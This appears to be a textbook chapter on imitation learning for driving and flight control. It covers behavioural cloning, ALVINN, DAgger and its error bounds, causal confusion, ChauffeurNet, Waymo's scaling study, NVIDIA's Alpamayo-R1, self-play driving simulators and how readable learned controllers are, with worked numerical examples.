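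Human demonstrations of drifting are scarce and expensive, so He, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a model-based controller as the expert in *At the Limit*. They trained a neural network on the controller's recorded inputs, then improved the network by reinforcement learning. The improved policy generally handled altered starting states, altered vehicle parameters and added noise better than either the expert or a policy trained only by imitation. All these tests used a simulated small car. Changing a simulated tyre's parameters can only reproduce differences that its equations include, and those equations may leave out some of what happens on a real road.

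## Copying the expert's actions directly, without a model

During the skid, Junior mostly replayed one driver's inputs in their original order. Behavioural cloning instead learns which action the expert took in each situation, so the controller can respond to a road or flight path that nobody recorded.

### A pilot's log turned into a decision tree

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) modified a flight simulator to log a pilot's actions. A learning program turned the log into a *decision tree*, a branching series of tests on the aircraft's state that ends in a control action. The group then converted the tree into autopilot code, which had to fly the simulated aircraft along a strictly defined flight plan.

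A person can read a decision tree, but the numbers in it may be misleading. For example, a tree might tell the autopilot to climb below 1,940 feet and level off above that, when the pilot was aiming for 2,000 feet. She was climbing at 30 feet per second, so she began to level off two seconds early. At 10 feet per second she would have waited until 1,980 feet, but the tree would still level off at 1,940. Her reaction time adds another error. If it is half a second, then at 30 feet per second the log pairs her stick movement with a height 15 feet above the one she was reacting to.

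In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut later compensated for both the pilot's reaction time and the pilot's anticipation of goals, which improved their system's performance. The system learned the pilot's goals separately from the control skill needed to reach them, and they could reuse the learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones. They presented their robust, reusable and readable clones as an answer to the limitations of earlier cloning, which suggests that earlier clones were often fragile and hard to read.

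### A van that steered from camera images

The autopilot read the aircraft's state directly from the simulator. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) gave a neural network a harder input, images from a camera and a laser range finder on the Navlab, a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version of ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) learned from 1,200 artificial road scenes, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road, although the system became known for copying a human driver.

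In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau explains that he stopped using the artificial scenes because they took hours to generate and a network trained on gentle artificial bends performed poorly on a sharp real one. He instead trained the network on live images and the steering of a person driving the van at about 4 miles per hour.

| | First version | Version trained from a driver |
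|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 × 32 camera image, 8 × 32 range image and one feedback unit | One 30 × 32 image |
| Hidden units | 29 | 5 |
| Output | 45 steering directions and one feedback unit | 30 steering directions |
| Preparation | About 6 hours to generate scenes and 45 minutes to train | About 5 minutes of driving |
| Speed | 0.5 metres per second, later 1.8 | 20 miles per hour (8.9 metres per second), the van's limit |

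The second network has only 4,950 connections. It learns to output a smooth hill of activity centred on the driver's steering direction, and the van steers towards the middle of the hill the network produces. Similar images therefore need similar outputs, which makes the task easier to learn.

A good driver keeps the van near the centre of the road, so her recordings contain no examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau warned in 1989 that the network would need to see such recoveries. For every camera image, his program therefore created 14 more, showing the road as it would look from further to the left or right. One version shifted the view by up to 1.75 metres. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes another version, which shifted the view by up to 1.25 metres and also rotated it by up to 6 degrees.

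For each altered image, Pomerleau calculated a new steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. For example, if the program shifts the view one metre to the right on a straight road and that point is 10 metres ahead, the correct response is a left turn with a radius of about 50 metres. The driver never demonstrated this turn, so the network learned such recoveries from Pomerleau's calculations and learned only normal driving from the driver.

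On long straight stretches, the network could also lose its ability to take bends. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a buffer of 200 training images and replaced 15 at a time. In one version, the program discarded the ten images with the lowest error and another five at random. The random removals kept the driver's occasional mistakes from accumulating in the buffer.

Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult junction. One network was trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. It drove well in the direction of training but swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau examined its hidden units and found that it relied mainly on the ditch, which was on the left when it drove the other way.

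### How one mistake leads to others

A cloned policy that drifts off course sees images unlike those in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake. This covariate shift can make a small error rate expensive. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability that the policy $\hat\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$ in the states the expert visits. If every step costs between 0 and 1, the expected total cost $J$ over $T$ steps satisfies

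$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. If each mistake added one point and didn't affect later steps, the extra cost would be only 0.1.

Suppose the expert's own cost is zero, the errors are spread evenly over the drive, and the first error takes the car off the road for good. The policy completes about 90 per cent of its drives without an error, and its average cost is 4.9. The worst case has the same average error rate, but all the errors occur at the first step. One drive in ten then goes wrong immediately and has a cost of 100, so the average cost is exactly 10.

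Most driving mistakes are less serious than this. If the car always recovers within five steps, the average cost is at most about 0.5. Bagnell therefore suggests reading $T$ as the time over which a mistake can have consequences, which may be much shorter than the drive. If $T$ is instead the full length of the drive, then at ALVINN's 25 images a second and this error rate, the bound reaches the maximum possible cost after 40 seconds and is useless for longer drives.

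Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed the problem in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. A linear policy steered the kart five times a second from a 25 × 19 pixel image. After the policy was trained on a person's driving, the kart fell off the track three or four times per lap, by Bagnell's account. The policy's errors on held-out recordings were close to those on the training data, so it had not overfitted. Training on more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed the driver recovering from a mistake.

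### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects the missing examples by letting the learner drive:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let this policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what action she would take in each of those states. Record her answers, but do not carry them out.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
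5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

If the policy steers too close to the edge, the next dataset includes the expert's steering corrections from that position. Keeping the old data stops the policy from getting worse at normal driving. The expert can also share control during the early rounds, so a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with irrelevant states.

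Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The last term does not grow with $T$ if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. With $u = 5$, $\epsilon_N = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the main term is 0.5, compared with 10 for plain cloning. If even the expert cannot recover from a mistake, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears. The error $\epsilon_N$ may also be larger than the error on the expert's own driving, because one policy has to handle both normal driving and recoveries.

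In the racing game, DAgger used about one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., a cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's later rounds included data from those situations, and its policies learned to get past the obstacles.

The Mario expert was a planning program that could label any number of states. The method is much harder to use with a human driver on a real road. In step 2 a half-trained policy controls the car, and in step 3 the driver turns a wheel that does not steer it. She normally judges her steering by the car's response, so her steering labels may be poor without it. She can take over before a crash, but then the data omit the states just beyond that point. Simulation avoids the danger only if its images and vehicle behaviour are close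 enough to the real ones.

DAgger also cannot provide information missing from the policy's input. Bagnell describes a small aircraft that learned to fly between forest trees almost as well as its human pilot. It sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Bagnell suggests giving such a controller a memory, but adding inputs also carries a risk.

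### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving a cloned policy more information can make it drive worse. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains this with the example of a camera that can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake in response to the light.

Suppose a ten-minute recording has 6,000 frames and ten stops, each with 30 frames of braking, and a dashboard light in each frame shows whether the brake was on in the previous one. The rule "brake if the light is on" is 99.7 per cent accurate on the recording, because it disagrees with the driver in only 20 frames, at the start and end of each stop. But a policy that follows this rule never brakes when it drives by itself, because the light comes on only after the brake has been used. If the dashboard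 had been out of view, the policy would have had to detect the hazard that made the driver brake. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard as a confounder, meaning a common cause of the braking and the light.

Pomerleau guarded against a similar shortcut in the first ALVINN. One input was the network's previous output for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. That output rarely changes between images, so the network could have copied it. He set this input to random values early in training, until the network had learned to determine the road's relative brightness from the image.

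De Haan and colleagues' method trains policies under different assumptions about which inputs cause the expert's actions, then chooses between them by letting them act or by asking the expert. In the braking example, the policies can be told apart when there is a hazard ahead and the light is off, because a policy that relies on the light would keep going. DAgger could also produce this situation, because its cloned policy would fail to brake and the expert would then label those frames.

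Learning a reward function does not automatically prevent causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* reports that Tien and colleagues found it in three robot tasks where the reward was learned from people's preferences, even with many comparisons.

### When longer tasks need not be harder

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analysed policies trained with *logarithmic loss*, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and is one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies. With $n$ demonstrations and probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's expected shortfall in total reward is at most

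$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95 per cent confidence, this is 14 per cent of $R$, however many steps the task has. If each step can earn one point, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$.

The proof is based on whole drives. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both face the same situations with the same probabilities. The chance of any disagreement during a drive is therefore the same whether the learner or the expert is driving, and this chance limits the possible loss. A policy that goes wrong on one drive in ten, as in the worst case above, has only about one chance in 38,000 of agreeing with the expert throughout 100 recorded drives. Among a million equally bad candidates, about 27 would match all 100 by luck, so a larger set of candidates requires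 more recordings.

The result depends on using the same policy, or at least shared parameters, at every step. If each step has its own policy, the quadratic growth can return, and DAgger can help. If the expert is inconsistent, the number of demonstrations may again have to grow with the square of the task's length. The candidate policies must also include the expert's, an assumption Bagnell considers generally far too strict.

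In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow as the tasks became longer. They still expect that asking the expert will help in practice, for reasons their assumptions leave out.

### Why continuous controls can be worse

The whole-drive argument counts exact agreements, but a learned steering angle will almost never match the driver's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system whose disturbances die away by themselves. The result applies to any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from recordings, including one obtained by inverse reinforcement learning without further trials.

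The proof uses two systems whose recordings are indistinguishable. Each has an expert whose corrections are right for that system but would destabilise the other, so any policy that imitates well risks destabilising one of the systems. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. If a policy's corrections make an error grow by 30 per cent per step, one millimetre becomes 19 centimetres after 20 steps and 2.6 metres after 30. In the group's simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually did better than every learned policy.

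This result concerns deliberately difficult systems, so it does not contradict the walking-robot experiment. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable, like a drifting car, no method can rule out exponential growth in error from recordings alone. But they also prove that ordinary cloning works if the expert's corrections keep the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Pomerleau's shifted images created some of that spread artificially.

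Engineers can also restrict the policy to a fixed set of actions, much as ALVINN divided steering into 30 directions. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, showed that the resulting rounding errors grow only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses the low-level controller that turns the policy's commands into motion. How strongly this controller reacts to deviations affects how the policy's errors spread.

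*Action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations, reduced the errors in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a bound that explains part of the benefit. Over $H$ steps, ordinary cloning can multiply errors by $2^H$, but chunks of $k$ actions limit the factor to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$ if the policy predicts whole chunks well. For 20 steps and chunks of five, the factor falls from about a million to about 1,300.

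A policy that chooses each action from an older state achieves the same reduction, so in this analysis the benefit comes from predicting actions from past states. In a car, both methods delay the response to anything new. At 30 metres per second, a car whose steering is fixed for half a second travels 15 metres before it can react.

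## Driving systems trained on large records of human driving

ALVINN learned to follow a road from about five minutes of a person's driving. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained driving models for Waymo, the robotaxi company, on 447,000 hours of driving by its human safety drivers. A record this large contains many examples of most ordinary situations, but dangerous ones are still rare, so developers add simulation, rewards and explicit penalties.

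The present systems grew out of two earlier ones. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained an NVIDIA network to steer from camera images. They argued that optimising all the steps together would work better than engineering lane detection, path planning and control separately. A follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), describes adding off-centre views with corrected steering, much as Pomerleau had done. At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, simplified the network's input by using a separate perception system to draw a map-like image of the road and surrounding traffic. The network predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. After training on nearly 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving, it could still get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.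 Bansal and colleagues then trained it with artificially disturbed paths and explicit penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

### Penalties and rewards for rare events

ChauffeurNet's training data contained no collisions, so the network had no direct evidence that they were bad. For each future moment $k$, the network estimates the probability $B_k(x,y)$ that the car will cover a given point of the image. The collision penalty is

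$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y),$$

where $O_k$ is 1 at points that another road user occupies and 0 elsewhere, and $WH$ is the number of points. The penalty has little effect once the network copies the recorded paths well, because those paths never overlap another car. Bansal and colleagues therefore shifted the middle of some paths by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They kept disturbed paths that ran into other cars or off the road. For a random half of the examples, they also switched off imitation altogether, so that the network learned only from the penalties and other supporting terms.

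The final network collided in 2 of 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, while the versions without all these changes collided in about half. It always recovered when it started out of position on a bend, which pure cloning never did. It was less reliable behind a slow car, where it sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. It also drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it "fully competitive" with conventional motion planning.

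ChauffeurNet learned its penalties from fixed examples. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, instead let a policy drive in simulation and learn from the consequences. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into 10-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by the likelihood that one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss in them. The policy $\pi$ then maximised

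$$E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,E_{\text{recordings}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the expected total reward when the policy drives in the simulator. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is ordinary cloning, which raises the probability of the human's recorded actions. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but elsewhere the guidance comes mainly from the reward.

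The reward contained only two safety terms. The collision term was zero when the nearest object was at least a metre away and fell by one point for each metre closer, so a gap of 40 centimetres scored −0.6. The road-edge term was zero when the car was at least a metre inside the edge, −1 at the edge, and −2 a metre or more beyond it. The policy had to learn everything else, including obeying traffic lights, from the recordings.

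Lu and colleagues compared four policies trained on the hardest tenth of the segments. A failure is a segment with at least one collision or departure from the road:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
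| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Imitation in the simulator trains the policy to reach the same states as the human while driving by itself, which counters the compounding errors of cloning. On the hardest segments, adding the reward reduced failures by a further 38 per cent, from roughly 51 to 31 in a test set of about 1,200 segments. Over all segments, the policy without the reward failed slightly less often, but the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less distance. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

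The simulator makes some of these failures hard to interpret. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did, so a car behind would hit the policy's car if it slowed more than the human driver had. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and found that 15 were collisions in which another vehicle hit the policy's car because it had departed from the recording. Imitation alone had 6 such collisions in 40 failures. A real driver might have braked in some of those cases, so the test may overstate how often the combined policy would fail. The test also cannot show how real traffic would respond to a car that drives more slowly than people do.

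### Predicting several road users together

Waymo's 2025 models predict the movements of eight road users at once, and the automated car can be one of them. The input comes from the perception system and includes the road layout, the traffic lights and the last five seconds of traffic. The output covers the next 11 seconds. Each road user moves in small steps from a fixed list, and the model gives every step on the list a probability. If $S$ is the scene and $a_t^m$ is the step that road user $m$ takes at time $t$, the probability of a whole future is

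$$P(\text{future}\mid S)=\prod_t\prod_m P\big(a_t^m\mid\text{everyone's earlier steps},S\big).$$

Suppose two cars reach a narrow gap together, and each is equally likely to go or wait. A model that predicts the cars separately gives a 25 per cent chance that both drive into the gap. In the joint model, both may also start in 25 per cent of the predicted futures, but each car's next step depends on what both cars have just done. If each then has a 20 per cent chance of continuing, both continue in 4 per cent of those cases, or 1 per cent of all predicted futures.

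As with the taxi routes, training maximises the probability of what people did. It uses no reward, so it has no separate penalty for a collision.

Baniodeh and colleagues adapted the prediction models for driving by briefly retraining them to predict only the automated car's movement along a given route. Ten times a second, a program draws 128 paths from the model and selects the one with the smallest average distance to the others, adjusted by a bonus for progress. The car follows that path until the next selection. This avoids the averaging problem from the helicopter work because the program always selects a path that the model proposed. If 80 paths pass two metres to the left of an obstacle's centre and 48 pass two metres to the right, the program selects one on the left, whereas the average of all the paths would run half a metre from the centre and probably hit the obstacle.

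The selected path went directly to the simulated car, so the experiment tested the learned model without the checks that Waymo's taxis may apply to a plan. Lu and colleagues describe one such check, a fallback layer of written rules that can overrule a learned planner. With a probabilistic model, a program can also apply rules while choosing the path. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that it could sample only paths that obey the speed limit.

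Prediction errors fell steadily as Baniodeh and colleagues used more computing power. With ten times as much computation, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Failures in simulated driving also fell. Better prediction had not meant better driving in ChauffeurNet, whose pure cloning version matched recorded paths more closely than the final version but drove much worse. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that prediction and driving improved together in their study because they varied only the scale of one design, whereas earlier comparisons had changed several things at once.

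The definition of failure also favours policies that drive like the human. A simulated drive failed if the car caused a collision or progressed much more or much less than the human had. A policy that waited longer than the human at a blind junction could fail, even if waiting was safer. The falling failure count is good evidence that the policy imitated humans more closely, but weaker evidence that it drove more safely.

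The recordings also show how other road users drive near a Waymo car. Models trained only on these road users could predict the Waymo car's driving reasonably well, and ten observed miles were as useful for training as two to three demonstrated miles. Engineers can collect such data without asking anyone to demonstrate, although in this study all of it came from traffic around Waymo's own vehicles.

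### A model that writes down a reason

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a *vision-language-action model*, a network that takes in images and produces both text and a planned movement. It uses camera images and the car's recent motion to generate a short reason for its next decision, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and then plans about six seconds of driving.

The recordings show what human drivers did, but people and programs added the reasons afterwards. For each decision, they label at most one of seven choices about speed and at most one of eight about the car's position or direction. They may cite only causes that were visible before the decision. In earlier datasets, labellers often saw the whole video and cited events that the driver could not yet have known about. The new labels avoid that error, but they are still an observer's guess at the driver's reasons. It is a separate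 question whether the trained model's stated reasons explain its own actions.

A part of the network called the action expert produces the movement by *flow matching*. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the training procedure. A program mixes a recorded sequence of controls $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t=(1-t)\epsilon+ta,$$

where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict $a-\epsilon$, the direction from the noise to the recording. For a single control with $a=-2$ and $\epsilon=1$, the halfway mixture is −0.5 and the correct direction is −3. In use, the program starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps until it reaches a plan. Different noise can produce different plans, so the network represents a probability distribution even though it does not list the probability of each plan.

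The plan specifies the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path for every tenth of a second, and fixed equations convert these into positions. At 10 metres per second on a bend with a radius of 50 metres, the heading changes by about 1.1 degrees per step. The equations prevent the path from jumping sideways, but they do not account for the limits of tyre grip. At 30 metres per second, the same bend would require a sideways acceleration of 18 metres per second squared, more than twice what the tyres could provide at a friction coefficient of 0.8. Such a plan is unlikely because the network was trained on human driving.

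After training the model to imitate human driving, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to improve its planned path, its written reason for that path and the agreement between the two. Another large model judged the quality of the reasons. NVIDIA claims that the resulting model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that predicted only trajectories. In simulation, the company says, the car left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. It also reports successful city driving with a response time of 99 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 1.4 metres.

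NVIDIA has released code for running the related Alpamayo 1 model. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) divides the model's operation into preprocessing, reasoning, action generation and postprocessing. None of these stages appears from its name to be an independent safety check, so a carmaker would probably have to supply one.

### Simulated drivers learned from real ones

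The Stanford helicopter group had to learn a model of how the helicopter responded to the controls. A car's response is easier to predict in ordinary driving, and Lu and colleagues used a simple two-dimensional model for it. Other road users are harder to predict, so engineers now fit models to recorded traffic and use them as simulators.

*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a model that could simulate traffic for testing a self-driving car. It learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, to give probabilities for every road user's next movement. Sampling one movement after another produces a complete traffic scene. Unlike replayed recordings, learned drivers can react to the car under test. Baniodeh and colleagues used a mixture of replayed and learned drivers.

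A driving system trained on recordings is limited by what they contain, and they contain very few crashes. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites averages of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres in the United States and one crash per 24,800 kilometres in San Francisco. At those rates, the 5.6 million miles in the Waymo study would include about 11 to 360 crashes, spread over 541 million training examples. This estimate is rough because safety drivers may crash more or less often than average.

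If a policy under test cuts in sharply, the simulated driver behind it has to respond to a situation its training data barely cover. The covariate shift that affects cloned policies therefore affects the simulator too. The simulated driver might brake more skilfully than a person would, making the dangerous manoeuvre look safe.

The problem is worse if the policy also learns in that simulator. If the simulated drivers always give way when another car pushes in, reinforcement learning will teach the policy to push in, because that saves time and never causes a simulated collision. Ross and Bagnell identified the same danger in planning with learned helicopter models. Real encounters with the new policy would help correct the simulator, but engineers cannot freely try dangerous manoeuvres on the road.

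### Learning to drive without human recordings

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy without any recordings of people, using *self-play*, in which one policy controls all the road users in a simulator and learns from all their experiences. Their simulator, Gigaflow, placed up to 150 road users on randomly distorted versions of eight maps. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, about 180 times the distance in the Waymo study, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

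The engineers themselves wrote the reward, which favoured reaching a destination and staying in lane, and penalised collisions, running red lights and abrupt movements, among other things. In the parking study, the learner inferred the weights on such terms from a driver's demonstrations. Here, each simulated road user received random weights, and the policy took those weights as an input, so it learned many driving styles at once, including some that ran red lights or drove against the traffic. Nobody had to find the right weights before training, but someone still has to choose them before the policy drives a car.

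The policy outperformed the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, without training on any of them:

| Benchmark | Length of a test | Control of the other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Several minutes, over 1 to 3 km | Written rules, with staged events such as a pedestrian darting out |
| nuPlan | 8 to 14 seconds | A car-following formula, along the centre of the lane |
| Waymax | 8 to 14 seconds | A car-following formula, along paths that people drove |

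These results show that the policy can handle unfamiliar maps and traffic that behaves differently from the policy. In the recorded scenarios, a formula controlled the other vehicles, and people supplied only the initial scenes and, in Waymax, those vehicles' paths. The benchmarks therefore did not test how people would react to the policy, although Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the scenarios as driving "amidst human drivers". The benchmarks also do not all measure the same skills, since nuPlan's score ignores red-light violations.

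In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and judged that only five were avoidable and the policy's fault. Simulated traffic caused more than half by behaving in ways the policy could not avoid, such as swerving into the car, and 42 per cent already existed when the scenario began. The researchers released videos of the reported infractions so that others can check these judgements. If they are right, the benchmark can measure little further improvement in the policy, and a higher score would be weak evidence of better driving.

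The paper also reports an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. This figure comes from Gigaflow itself, where the other road users were copies of the same policy with weights that favoured safety. It isn't comparable with the human average of 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, because human drivers share the road with careless and distracted people.

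The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, with some noise and missing information, so it did not have to find them in camera images. It never drove a real car. According to *SHRED* (2026), the simulated pedestrians moved by the same bicycle model as the cars. *SHRED* trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians with separate equations and rewards. It also describes another system, TerraTransfer, that connects a self-play policy to a vision network without expert demonstrations.

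*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the eventual aim is to use them on real roads. The policies usually turned from the correct lane and got through the constructed intersection tests without collisions. But they did worse than Gigaflow on CARLA and Waymax, ignored stop signs and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines. They also relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.

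Self-play can encourage that reliance because the other drivers are copies of the policy. A reward for avoiding collisions can teach the copies a shared convention, but it may not be the one people use. For example, when two cars meet on a narrow street, the copies might learn to let the faster car go first. This would work among the copies and earn a high reward, but a person approaching at speed might expect the other car to go first.

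Recordings of human driving can supply information that self-play lacks about how people drive. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play but adds a reward for behaviour to which a model of human driving assigns a high probability. The policy can then learn from its own collisions without drifting too far from human habits. However, if the model is wrong about a rare situation, the added reward will favour the wrong behaviour.

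Even a small amount of human data may help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps without demonstrations had a collision rate of 34.6 per cent among vehicles controlled by a car-following formula. Adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations reduced this to 22.4 per cent. Three hours reduced it less, to 25.5 per cent. Increasing the number of maps to 1,000 had a larger effect, reducing the rate to 10.1 per cent without demonstrations, and with 50,000 maps it fell to 7.6 per cent.

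## What can be read from the learned models

The Stanford helicopter's baseline model and a driving network both come from recordings of skilled people, but they differ in how much of the skill they make explicit. An engineer can say which of the helicopter model's fifteen coefficients stands for drag, but nobody can point to the one parameter, among the network's millions or billions, that makes the car slow down for a pedestrian. We can compare the two by asking whether a person can read a given component, whether it can be tested against data separately from the rest of the controller, and whether changing it changes the behaviour in a predictable way.

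| Component | Readable? | Testable separately? | Predictable effect when changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion coefficients | Yes, most have a physical label | Yes, against any recorded flight | Mostly, in familiar kinds of flight |
| Intended trajectory | Yes, as a plotted path | Partly, against the dynamics and the pilot's opinion | Yes, if the helicopter can fly the new path |
| Bias curve | Yes, as an error at each moment | Yes, on new flights of the same manoeuvre | Only on that manoeuvre |
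| Reward weights | Yes, alongside the feature definitions | No, only through the paths a planner computes | The direction, but not the amount |
| Decision tree | Yes, if it is small | Yes, branch by branch against the log | For one decision, but not for a whole flight |
| Driving network | No | Only as a whole | Rarely |

The motion coefficients describe the helicopter best, but they are not pure measurements of it. Abbeel and colleagues report that the coefficients were typically larger when they fitted them to make simulations match several seconds of recorded flight than when they used least squares. The "drag" coefficient therefore depends partly on which prediction errors the engineer chose to minimise.

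Reward weights are easy to read, but changing them can alter behaviour abruptly. In the earlier parking example, the car could reverse for 10 units of distance or drive forwards for 60. With a forward weight of 1, the car still reverses when the reverse weight rises from 1 to 5, because the penalty for reversing is only 50, compared with 60 for driving forwards. Raising the reverse weight to 7 increases that penalty to 70, so the car drives forwards instead.

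The later effects of changing a decision tree are hard to predict. If an engineer raises the height at which an autopilot levels off from 1,940 to 1,960 feet, she knows exactly which states will now lead to a different action, but the aircraft will then be at a different height and speed for every later test.

### An error without a cause

The bias curve shows where in a manoeuvre the baseline model is wrong, but not why. Abbeel and colleagues list airflow, rotor speed and the response of the control motors among the things missing from the helicopter's state. Several of these could produce the same curve. For example, if the rotor slows by 10 per cent during a hard pull-out, its thrust falls by about 19 per cent, because lift grows roughly with the square of rotor speed. Descending air could reduce thrust by the same amount even with the rotor at full speed.

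The cause of the error matters if someone fits a stronger engine. If the rotor had been slowing down, the new engine would remove the error, and the old correction would make the predictions worse. If the airflow was responsible, the correction would probably still be needed. An engineer could tell which by measuring rotor speed, which the group measured for its engine-off landings using a magnet on the rotor shaft and a sensor on the body.

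### Readable parts in an unreadable controller

The Stanford engineers chose their controller's cost weights, and they could plot its target path and label most of the coefficients in its baseline model. They still had trouble describing what the controller computed from these parts.

They looked at the cost-to-go, the expected cost from a given deviation to the end of the flight. LQR expresses it as $e^\top P e$, where $e$ is the list of deviations and $P$ is a matrix. In an invented example with only a sideways position error $x$ and a sideways velocity error $v$, let the cost-to-go be

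$$2x^2 + 2xv + 2v^2 .$$

A helicopter one metre to the right of its path and moving right at one metre per second has a cost-to-go of 6. If it is moving back towards the path at the same speed, the cost-to-go is 2. The *eigenvectors* of the matrix are the combinations of errors that contribute to the cost independently, and the *eigenvalues* give the cost of each. Here the eigenvectors can be described in plain words as "off to one side and moving away", with an eigenvalue of 3, and "off to one side and moving back", with an eigenvalue of 1.

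Abbeel and colleagues found that the six largest of the real matrix's 17 eigenvalues made up 97 per cent of the total for most of the trajectory, which suggested that a short description was possible. But when they inspected the main eigenvectors, they found none that were consistently dominant. An engineer could work out which errors mattered most at one moment of the flight, but the answer would not hold for the rest of it. The 97 per cent figure also depends on the units, since measuring position in centimetres instead of metres would change the eigenvalues.

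### Why learned rewards are not motives

Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so reading learned weights as the driver's motives is risky.

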